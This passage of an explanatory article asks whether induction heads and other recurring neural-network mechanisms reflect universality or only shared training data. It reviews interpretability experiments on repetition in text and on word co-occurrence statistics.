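# Does convergence caused by shared training data count as universality in neural networks?

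## What does it mean to call a mechanism in a neural network universal?

In neural network research, universality is the claim that the same features and mechanisms form in separately trained networks. A mechanism is an identifiable part of a trained network, or several parts working together, that carries out a computation someone can describe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for mechanisms by starting from a network's internal numbers and trying to reconstruct the procedure that produces its output. Many of their studies use toy or small models. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), findings from small models may carry over to large ones that nobody has examined if universality holds, but otherwise every model needs its own investigation.

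The best-known candidate for a universal mechanism in language models is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, and a close analogue in a model with a quite different design. All these models learned from similar text, and text repeats itself, so a component that exploits repetition would help any of them predict the next word. Induction heads may therefore recur because of how networks learn, which would be evidence of universality, or only because of the text they were trained on.

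### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text up according to a fixed vocabulary; in an example that Rai and colleagues use, the surname Dursley comes out as "D", "urs" and "ley". For each token the model looks up an embedding vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and more in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it:

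vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted mix of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. One head may put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another puts weight on tokens several sentences earlier. The feed-forward part of the layer transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

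Next-token training begins with random weights. The training program repeatedly feeds in text and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody specifies what kinds of attention heads the model should have, so any specialised heads in the finished model result from this procedure and this text.

Researchers also ask what information the vectors hold, usually by training a linear probe, a simple linear classifier or regression that reads a property off a model's internal vectors. To probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher collects the vectors for sentences already labelled positive or negative, fits one weight per coordinate, and checks the predictions on new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a successful probe establishes only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires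 an intervention, such as erasing the probe's direction from the vectors and checking whether the output changes. Even then, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may also hold it elsewhere. So a probe that succeeds in ten models shows that all ten hold the same information, but not that they share a mechanism.

### The claim of 2020

The current idea of universality comes from research on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The third was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's vector space that responds to something in the input, and a circuit as a set of features with the weighted connections between them. They did not present universality as new. Earlier work on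 "convergent learning" had already reported that different networks develop highly correlated neurons.

Their own evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features appeared in image classifiers of several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some neurons responded to curves, and others responded to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The same features appeared in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of the more usual ImageNet. Changing the dataset is a fair but mild test, because both datasets consist of photographs, and curved edges are about as common in photographs of kitchens as in photographs of dogs.

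Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were true in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in once and consult for every model. If it were "mostly false", researchers would have to study only the few models that matter most to society and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others don't.

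Researchers now mostly debate intermediate forms of universality. Barez and colleagues distinguish between weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns but encode them differently, and strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find the weak version better supported, and say that the degree of convergence depends on model size, architecture and training data. A claim of universality must therefore state which range of models it covers before anyone can check it.

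### When two mechanisms count as the same

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a model instance by its architecture *A*, initial parameters *θ*, and training dataset *D*. Calling a mechanism universal then means that it recurs across models that differ in some or all of these, and the claim can specify which.

A claim of universality must also specify what recurs across models. Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so even two models with the same architecture and data need not use head 1 of layer 3 for the same job. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models can correspond. The minimum is functional correspondence, which means that the parts do the same job, wherever they sit. Parts correspond developmentally if they appear at a similar point in training, for instance after two billion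 tokens, and positionally if they occupy the same layer or the same relative depth. They correspond relationally if they have the same relationship to other parts, as when heads of one kind always sit in the layer right after heads of another. They correspond configurationally if they occupy a similar region of weight space. According to Trott, induction heads meet all of these criteria except the configurational one.

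He applied two of the criteria to a simpler component, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used Pythia, a family of open research models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. (Changing the seed changes a model's random starting weights.) In nearly all of the models, the behaviour emerged at around a thousand training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent than the time at which they formed.

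All 36 models, however, were trained on the same data. Trott chose this narrow sample deliberately, reasoning that if agreement fails there, it will fail anywhere. But because *θ* and model size varied while *D* stayed fixed, the common timetable could result from how transformers learn or from the text they learned from.

### A two-way test

Separating those possibilities takes two experiments on a mechanism that several models share. The first changes the data distribution, keeps the learner fixed, and checks whether the mechanism still forms. The data distribution is the statistical pattern of the text, meaning which tokens occur, how often, and alongside which other tokens. The learner is everything in training except the data: the architecture, the initial weights, the objective that training tries to improve, and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights. The second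 experiment keeps the data fixed and changes the learner. If the agreement between models disappears when the data changes but largely survives when the learner changes, it is data-driven convergence.

| | Agreement survives a new learner | Agreement disappears with a new learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement disappears with new data** | Data-driven convergence | The mechanism needs this data and this learner together |
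| **Agreement survives new data** | Something common to every run is responsible, or the changes were too small | Learner-driven convergence |

The lower left cell needs care because two different sets of documents can still share the statistic that matters. Two web corpora may have no pages in common and still both be full of repeated names and phrases. A head that exploits repetition would survive a swap between them, and we would learn little from that. The test is informative only when the experimenter changes the particular statistic suspected of producing the mechanism.

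Suppose that somebody runs it properly and the result lands in the upper left cell. There are two ways to take that.

On the learning reading, a recurring mechanism reveals something about how networks learn to solve problems. Many different mechanisms might have worked for predicting what comes next in the text, yet separate networks learned the same one.

On the data reading, the same mechanism reveals only a regularity in the shared text. Any sufficiently flexible learner would have picked up that regularity, so finding it in a tenth model adds nothing to what the first nine showed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) comes near this view, though it doesn't present it as disappointing, when it suggests that "in studying neural networks we may ultimately be studying the structure of data".

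### Shared corpora, shared tokenizers

Published models are poorly suited to the two-way test because their developers drew on the same sources. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit, as arguably a foundational building block of language-model development. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, trace this practice to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and say that nearly all language models since have shared its recipe of filtered Common Crawl plus digitised books. Corpora with different names can contain much of the same text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared sources of training text in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and found that the largest overlaps were all between derivatives of Common Crawl. Two Turkish collections by independent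 teams had 9.19 billion tokens in common.

The datasets overlap, but each team's filtering leaves detectable differences. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examined seven of the largest open corpora derived from Common Crawl and found that one can tell fairly reliably which of them a passage came from. So *D* varies among published models, though nobody chose the amount of variation for an experiment.

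Models trained on the same text also tend to produce measurably similar outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) scores how alike two models' outputs are, and pairs with no documented relationship score about 0.15. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia come from different organisations and have different tokenizers and training recipes, but both were trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and they score 0.35. A version of RWKV trained on the Pile scores 0.43 with Pythia, even though it is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Because the score compares only outputs, two models could score high while working differently inside. Still, a researcher who finds the same attention head in Pythia and Cerebras-GPT can't treat the two findings as independent observations.

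The tokenizer is hard to place on either side of the test. It is a design choice, like the architecture, but it also determines what the tokens are, so changing it changes which units occur in the same text, how often and next to what. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. The study gave eight text encoders, models that turn a passage into a vector, identical further training and then measured how each responded to corrupted input. With scrambled words, the spread between the models shrank from 14.3% to 2.8%. With scrambled characters, it fell only from 29.7% to 13.0%, which the study attributes to the tokenizers, since each splits a misspelt word differently. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) notes that internal features match better between models with the same tokenizer.

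Both confounds are present in *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), one of the more careful comparisons across architectures. The paper compares a small Pythia transformer with Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention heads. The researchers broke each model's internal vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes each vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 they found for a second Pythia model with a different random seed. Two autoencoders fitted to the same model gave 0.81.

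This is a good result for the learner half of the two-way test, but it is limited evidence of universality in any wider sense, because both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues also observe that the feature pairs with near-perfect correlation are mostly very simple and respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. The shared vocabulary is an obvious reason for both models to have such features.

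Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compared nineteen models from seven tokenizer groups and found that model family predicted agreement better than tokenizer did. The paper acknowledges that family and tokenizer are still confounded. It did not control for differences in training corpora, so it makes no claims about them.

The data half of the test is harder to carry out, but one way is to compare models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared transformers that had each learned from a single language, on separate corpora, and found that a rotation could align one model's representation of a sentence with another's representation of its translation. The models' representations therefore agreed even though their training tokens were very different. The agreement was stronger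 between related languages, as one would expect if similarities in the text caused part of it. People writing in different languages also describe much the same world, so the corpora still had content in common.

Another way is to use text from elsewhere. Langlais and colleagues assembled Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed material, and trained two small models on it. When they compared it with the thousand largest web domains in FineWeb, a popular web corpus, fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. But its nineteenth-century periodicals and European legal documents also repeat names and phrases, so an induction head would be just as useful in a model trained on them. To remove that regularity, an experimenter has to write or edit the training text.

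## Do induction heads form because text repeats itself?

Induction heads form largely because text repeats itself. Researchers have edited and written training text to control how often it repeats, and small transformers don't form induction heads when that text repeats too little. But single-layer transformers don't normally form them on any text, and experiments that separated repetition from other regularities of language didn't clearly show that repetition alone is enough.

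### How the circuit completes a phrase

Suppose a model is reading a story about the Dursleys, and its tokenizer cuts the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has already appeared once, and the model has just reached "urs" for the second time. An induction head makes "ley" more likely as the next token. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, and Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, divides their joint work into four operations:

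1. At the first "ley", the head in the earlier layer attends to the token immediately before it, which is "urs". It chooses that token by position alone.
2. The same head copies the identity of "urs" into the vector for "ley". The copy goes into a separate part of the vector, which now records both that the token is "ley" and that "urs" came before it.
3. At the second "urs", the induction head in the later layer compares the current token with these records. It finds the match at "ley" and attends there.
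4. The induction head copies the identity of "ley" into the current vector, and the model's final step turns this into a higher probability for "ley".

The circuit needs two layers because an attention head determines where to attend by comparing the current token's vector with the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at "ley" contains nothing about the preceding "urs" until the first head copies that information there, so without that head the second "urs" would have nothing to match.

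A model could also predict "ley" from memory, because "ley" usually followed "urs" in its training text. To rule this out, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by what they do when a model reads a random sequence of tokens twice. During the second pass, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability. Memories of the training text don't help, because the order is random.

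The attention half of this definition gives a number, the prefix-matching score. For a random sequence of *n* tokens shown twice, it is

score = (1/*n*) × the sum, over positions *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*, of *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1)

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head gives to position *j* when the model is at position *i*. If *n* is 50, position 51 repeats position 1, so the head should attend to position 2. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

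### A sudden onset

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. (Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, measured here in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.) Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there until the end of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window in models with more than one layer.

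The models' predictions changed as one would expect if some of their heads had started copying. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, the last token of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, since the phrase occurs several times. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Apart from a few experiments with small models, Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order, which weakens the common onset as evidence for universality. The small models that they trained on a different dataset went through the same change. Order doesn't seem to be essential either. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that induction heads formed again when a 14-million-parameter Pythia model was trained on its usual corpus in a different order. In both cases, though, the training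 text still repeated itself.

### Bursts and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the properties of data that lead a transformer to learn from context. They used sequences of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by its label, and then one more character for the model to label. A given character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels in its weights or look for the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so that it could get the answer only from the sequence.

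The transformer learned to use context only when the data were bursty and contained many rare classes. In bursty data, an item that appears once in a sequence tends to appear there several times, even if it is rare overall, as names do in natural text. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 made the transformer rely more on context, and so did variation within a class. A model that saw each character in 20 people's handwriting used context more than one that always saw the same image of it, because the variation hindered memorising more than copying.

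In most of these experiments, a model learned to memorise or to use context, but not both. It learned both when class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, so the second most common class appeared about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern.

Suitable data were not enough, however. Chan and colleagues trained two types of recurrent network, with as many layers and parameters as the transformer, on the same kind of sequences, and neither ever did better than chance on the new characters.

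Chan and colleagues measured the ability to use context but didn't identify the mechanism behind it. Reddy identified it in a smaller version of the experiment, replacing the images with random vectors and the 12-layer transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. The same properties of the data had the same effects, and the ability appeared abruptly, together with an induction head. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. One set how strongly tokens attended to their predecessors in the first layer, and the other set how strongly the second layer responded to a match. With the classifier on top, this model reproduced all the effects of the data.

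Reddy suggests that these effects come from a race between two ways of reducing the loss. Many classes, or varied ones, slow down memorising, while several examples in the context speed up copying. Once either method has brought the loss close to zero, the network has little left to learn from. Under Zipf's law, the network memorises the common classes but can still reduce its loss on the many rare ones by copying.

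I think this supports the learning reading more than it first appears to, because either method would have produced correct answers on the training data. The data's statistics affected which method the network reached first but didn't rule out the other.

The outcome of the race could also depend on chance. In Reddy's standard set-up, each sequence contained at most eight of 32 possible labels, and the network began by slowly learning to guess among the labels present. This phase trained the classifier enough for the attention layers to become useful. The circuit then formed quickly, because each part does little until the others have started to work. When Reddy removed the slow phase by putting every possible label into every sequence, only two of six random seeds learned to use context, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

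### How much repetition is enough?

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, moved these experiments to next-token prediction. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text from the CC-100 corpus. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, but some had 12 or 24 layers. For comparison, they measured published Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

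They first varied the context size, the number of tokens that a model can process at once. Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens formed no induction heads. In CC-100, more than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so these models had almost no repetition to learn from. As the context grew, the heads became stronger.

Context size affects more than repetition, so Aoyama and colleagues also ran a test with it fixed at 64 tokens, selecting passages by whether they contained a repeated pair. Induction heads were stronger when a larger share of passages contained one, and no heads formed when only 30% did. This is the data half of the two-way test, done on natural English with the learner unchanged. Its weakness is that passages without repeated pairs probably also differ from others in style and subject.

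Repetition had no significant effect on when the heads formed. That depended on the context size and the batch size, which is the number of passages that the model processes between one adjustment of its weights and the next. Across 35 models, a simple formula predicted the onset:

updates before onset = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Here *B* is the batch size and *C* the context size. After conversion to tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed onsets. Model size made no detectable difference, and repeating six configurations with new random seeds changed little. The formula gives an onset of about 16 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and a context size of 64, and about 800 million for Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048.

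This may explain why previous-token heads form at about the same time in Pythia models of different sizes, as Trott found. Those models share a batch size and a context size, which would be enough to produce the same timing if previous-token heads follow a similar law to the induction heads that depend on them. The shared corpus would not be needed to explain it.

To control repetition more precisely, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of CC-100 and set two rates. *Frequency* (*P*_A) is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. *Reliability* (*P*_B) is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

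The researchers trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Induction heads formed when both rates were high enough, and reliability mattered more. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. They never formed at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency. A head that copies the previous continuation would usually be wrong on such text.

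From the 60 models Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary:

*P*_B = 0.156 × *P*_A^(−0.378)

When 1% of tokens are repeats, reliability must reach about 0.89. The required reliability falls to 0.37 when 10% are repeats and to 0.20 when 50% are. This boundary is where the fitted prefix-matching score is one half, so weaker heads can form somewhat below it, as they did, for example, with 10% repeats and a reliability of 0.3.

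The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. Aoyama and colleagues measured both rates in four corpora. The table compares their figures for passages of 64 GPT-2 tokens with the reliability the formula requires.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
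| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile is above the boundary, yet models with a 64-token context formed induction heads on CC-100, which is far below it. The comparison is rough because the generated passages had the chosen rates only in their second half. The generated text also spread its repetitions evenly over all tokens, whereas in natural text, names and set phrases probably repeat much more reliably than the average token, and a model could learn to copy from those. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether even spreading is a realistic imitation of language. Their grid is good evidence that induction heads need reliable repetition, but I wouldn't use its numbers as thresholds for real corpora.

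The tokenizer also adds to the repetition. If it splits a name into three tokens, each recurrence of the name repeats two pairs of adjacent tokens, while a name that is a single token creates no repeated pair by itself. In CC-100, the reliability at 64 tokens is 0.09 with T5's tokenizer, which has about 32,000 entries, and 0.06 with LLaMA-3's, which has about 128,000. Part of the regularity that produces induction heads therefore comes from how developers tokenize the text.

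### Other regularities in the text

Aoyama and colleagues next used nine artificial languages in place of the word-pair statistics of English. The languages differed in whether word frequencies followed Zipf's law, a uniform distribution or a bell curve. They also differed in whether the current word affects the next one, which the researchers call local dependency, and in whether words belong to categories whose members have similar successors, as nouns and verbs do. Categories require local dependency, so only nine of the twelve combinations were possible.

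When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, none of the nine languages produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, all six languages with local dependency produced them, and the three without it did not. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with Zipfian frequencies, local dependency and categories produced them. That language was the closest of the nine to a natural language.

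Judged by the prefix-matching score, which measures only where a head attends, repetition is necessary but not sufficient. But on highly repetitive text without local dependency, some models scored well on other tests, such as how much a head's output favours the correct token and how often the model predicts the repetition. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy, but they suggest that these heads might carry out induction in some other way. If so, repetition alone can produce the behaviour, and the additional regularities only determine whether the familiar circuit produces it.

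An informal experiment with much smaller transformers (5,000 to 10,000 parameters) shows that a different pattern of repetition can produce a different mechanism. Each training sequence was a random block of six letters repeated four times, so everything after the sixth letter was predictable. Two adjacent letters in a block had only a one in 26 chance of being the same.

Besides copying, the models learned to lower the probability of letters that had just appeared. In one model, two of the four heads mostly attended to the last few letters and suppressed them, and the experimenter called these "anti-induction heads". This suppression helped on most sequences but not on those such as AABBCC, where the same model's loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31.

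Ordinary induction heads would have been enough to solve the task, but the models also learned to suppress letters. The experimenter guesses that suppression helped because there were only six letters to choose from, so ruling out three halved the options. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that a model can learn more than one mechanism from repetition, and that the pattern of repetition affects which ones it learns.

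### What the network contributes

An induction head also completes random sequences that no training document contained. According to Olsson and colleagues, this shows it implements a simple algorithm and doesn't depend on a fixed table of which token follows which. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that did more than literal copying. When the model read the same passage in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word. The same head also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

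In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced each attention head's output with its average over a corpus for the current token. This made the head work much like a lookup table, since the surrounding text no longer affected its output. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged in Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. It began to raise the loss around the onset of induction, when the models started to depend on context specific to the passage.

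Recent theoretical work makes me doubt that the step from table to algorithm must come from the network, even though the text contains only particular words in particular orders. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to look up the label of an item in a list of item-label pairs. The analysis assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that the data are symmetric, meaning that rotating all the item vectors together leaves their distribution unchanged, so no item is special.

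Under these assumptions, Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move the network's weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. With vectors of 64 numbers, the model has about 115,000 weights. The proof relies on the symmetry of the data. Because no item is special in the data, the average update can't treat any item specially, so the network can only learn rules that apply to all items alike. In their experiments, three of the 19 directions were prominent at the end of training, and together they formed an induction head. One made each label attend to the item before it, another made the final item attend to the matching label, and the third passed that label to the output. When only these three directions were allowed to change, the head formed slightly sooner.

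In this model, the network learns a general rule because nothing else improves its predictions on the data. Natural text is much less symmetric, since some words are common and many tend to appear beside particular others. But names, numbers and rare terms are nearly interchangeable for copying, and a rule that works for all of them predicts better than any table of pairs. The fact that induction heads work on random tokens is therefore compatible with the view that they form because text repeats itself.

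The same theory predicts that, in the simplified task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. The results probably differ because a longer list in Muşat's task only adds wrong answers to search through, while a longer passage of natural text also adds repeated pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar disagreement with another study. They suspect that at very long contexts the difficulty of the search may outweigh the benefit of the extra repeated pairs, in which case their formula would stop working.

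The need for two layers is better evidence that the network matters. Olsson and colleagues' ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little ability to learn from context, although the text they read was as repetitive as everyone else's. To test the explanation, the researchers altered the attention mechanism. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a "key" at each earlier position, and in the altered version each key could include part of the key before it:

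new key at *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "ley" already contains some information about "urs", so the model doesn't need a previous-token head to put it there. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. Aoyama and colleagues note that even an ordinary one-layer transformer can in principle perform induction if its vectors are exponentially larger, but nobody builds language models that way.

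Changing the architecture can also change what a network learns from the same repetition. The model with the two suppressing heads, which had one layer and these altered keys, did about as well on the repeated blocks as an ordinary two-layer model (a loss of 1.24 against 1.40). The experimenter then gave both models strings that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF. The two-layer model strongly favoured returning to the first block, while the one-layer model leaned towards repeating the second. The training data did not favour either continuation, so the difference must have come from the networks.

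The result of the two-way test for induction heads therefore depends on which learners the claim covers. Transformers with at least two layers form induction heads across changes of size, random seed and data order, but not when the text contains too little reliable repetition. Within that range, induction heads are a good example of data-driven convergence. If the claim also covers one-layer transformers and the recurrent networks that Chan and colleagues tried, induction heads depend on a suitable learner as well as suitable data. A model of quite different design has a close analogue, which suggests that repetition makes copying useful in many kinds of network, but the circuit of two attention heads is how a transformer does the copying.

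## Can word statistics alone predict what a model represents?

Word statistics predict much of, but not all of, how language models represent months, years and places. If you plot a language model's internal vectors for the twelve months along the two directions in which they vary most, they form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other. This is evidence about what models represent and not about how they use it, because the circle is an arrangement of vectors rather than a procedure like an induction head.

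### From word counts to vectors

The derivation starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and simpler than language models. They give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, and they learn only from co-occurrence. Write *P*(*i*) for the frequency of word *i*, and *P*(*i*, *j*) for how often words *i* and *j* appear within a short distance of each other (up to 16 words in these experiments). If two words had nothing to do with each other, *P*(*i*, *j*) would equal *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*). The normalised co-occurrence matrix *M* measures the departure from that:

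*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive if they appear together more often, and negative if less often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

Training word2vec amounts, approximately, to looking for vectors whose dot products reproduce *M* as closely as possible. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by *M* merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word:

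coordinate of word *i* = entry *i* of the eigenvector × √|eigenvalue|

A model with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Anyone with the counts can therefore calculate the embeddings directly. Karkada and colleagues did so for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion tokens of text.

They then assumed that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. January should co-occur with March as strongly as April does with June, and December with January as strongly as July with August. This is roughly true in Wikipedia, where co-occurrence falls about exponentially as the interval grows.

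Under this assumption, each row of the months' part of *M* is the row above it shifted one place. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves whatever numbers the row contains. Every month follows the same pattern, so multiplying a wave by the matrix can make it larger or smaller but can't change its frequency.

### Four seasons on a square

Four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the row for winter is (1, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2), with the seasons in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn. These invented numbers mean that "winter" appears near another "winter" three times as often as chance would predict, near "spring" or "autumn" about 1.2 times as often, and near "summer" about half as often. Moving the row along gives the full matrix:

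| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winter** | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Spring** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **Summer** | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Autumn** | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

It has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Shape over the year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | constant | 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | cosine, one cycle | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
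| (0, 1, 0, −1) | sine, one cycle | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | two cycles | 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0 |

Before plotting vectors, researchers usually subtract their mean. This removes the constant eigenvector, which gives every season the same coordinate. The two-cycle eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0 and contributes nothing, so only the two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues remain. Scaling these to length 1 and multiplying by √1.6 puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). These points are the corners of a square, in the order of the year.

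Twelve months produce five such pairs of waves, with one to five cycles a year, and a single wave with six. Because co-occurrence falls steadily as months get further apart, the one-cycle pair has the largest eigenvalue, and a plot of the top two directions shows a circle. The two-cycle pair comes next and bends the circle into a saddle. Earlier researchers had seen this saddle in three-dimensional plots of month vectors but didn't know what caused it.

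### From Wikipedia to a language model

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with their Wikipedia embeddings and with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. In all three, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't wrap around. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map, and the leading patterns again looked much alike.

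The comparison is largely visual. The theory also tends to get the absolute size of the patterns wrong, because it assumes that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, whereas about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. It correctly predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes.

For the two-way test, going from a matrix calculation to a transformer is a drastic change of learner, and the arrangement persists. Counts from Wikipedia also predicted vectors in a model trained on far more than Wikipedia, so the statistic isn't specific to one corpus. But Gemma was the only generative language model in the comparison, so this is better evidence for the theory than for universality.

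### Deleting the months' own statistics

The circle of months does not come only from how the months co-occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-to-month entries in the Wikipedia matrix to 0, as if the months had no tendency to appear together, and calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

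The information came from other words. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Two months that share such neighbours get similar vectors even if they never appear together. To check this, the researchers built a tiny matrix of only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without month-to-month entries, and recovered the order of the year. They could not recover it when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words.

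Deleting 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries has little effect because seasonality affects so many of the others. The eigenvalues associated with seasonality grow with the number of seasonal words, so the missing entries hardly change them. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions also can't reproduce every entry for 25,000 words, so it keeps the broad patterns, which fill the gap. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the gap too.

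In the data half of the two-way test, an experimenter who removed only the sentences that mention two months would still find the circle and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on the data. The deletion experiment is also limited because Karkada and colleagues edited a table of counts and did not retrain a language model on edited text.

### The world and the accidents of the text

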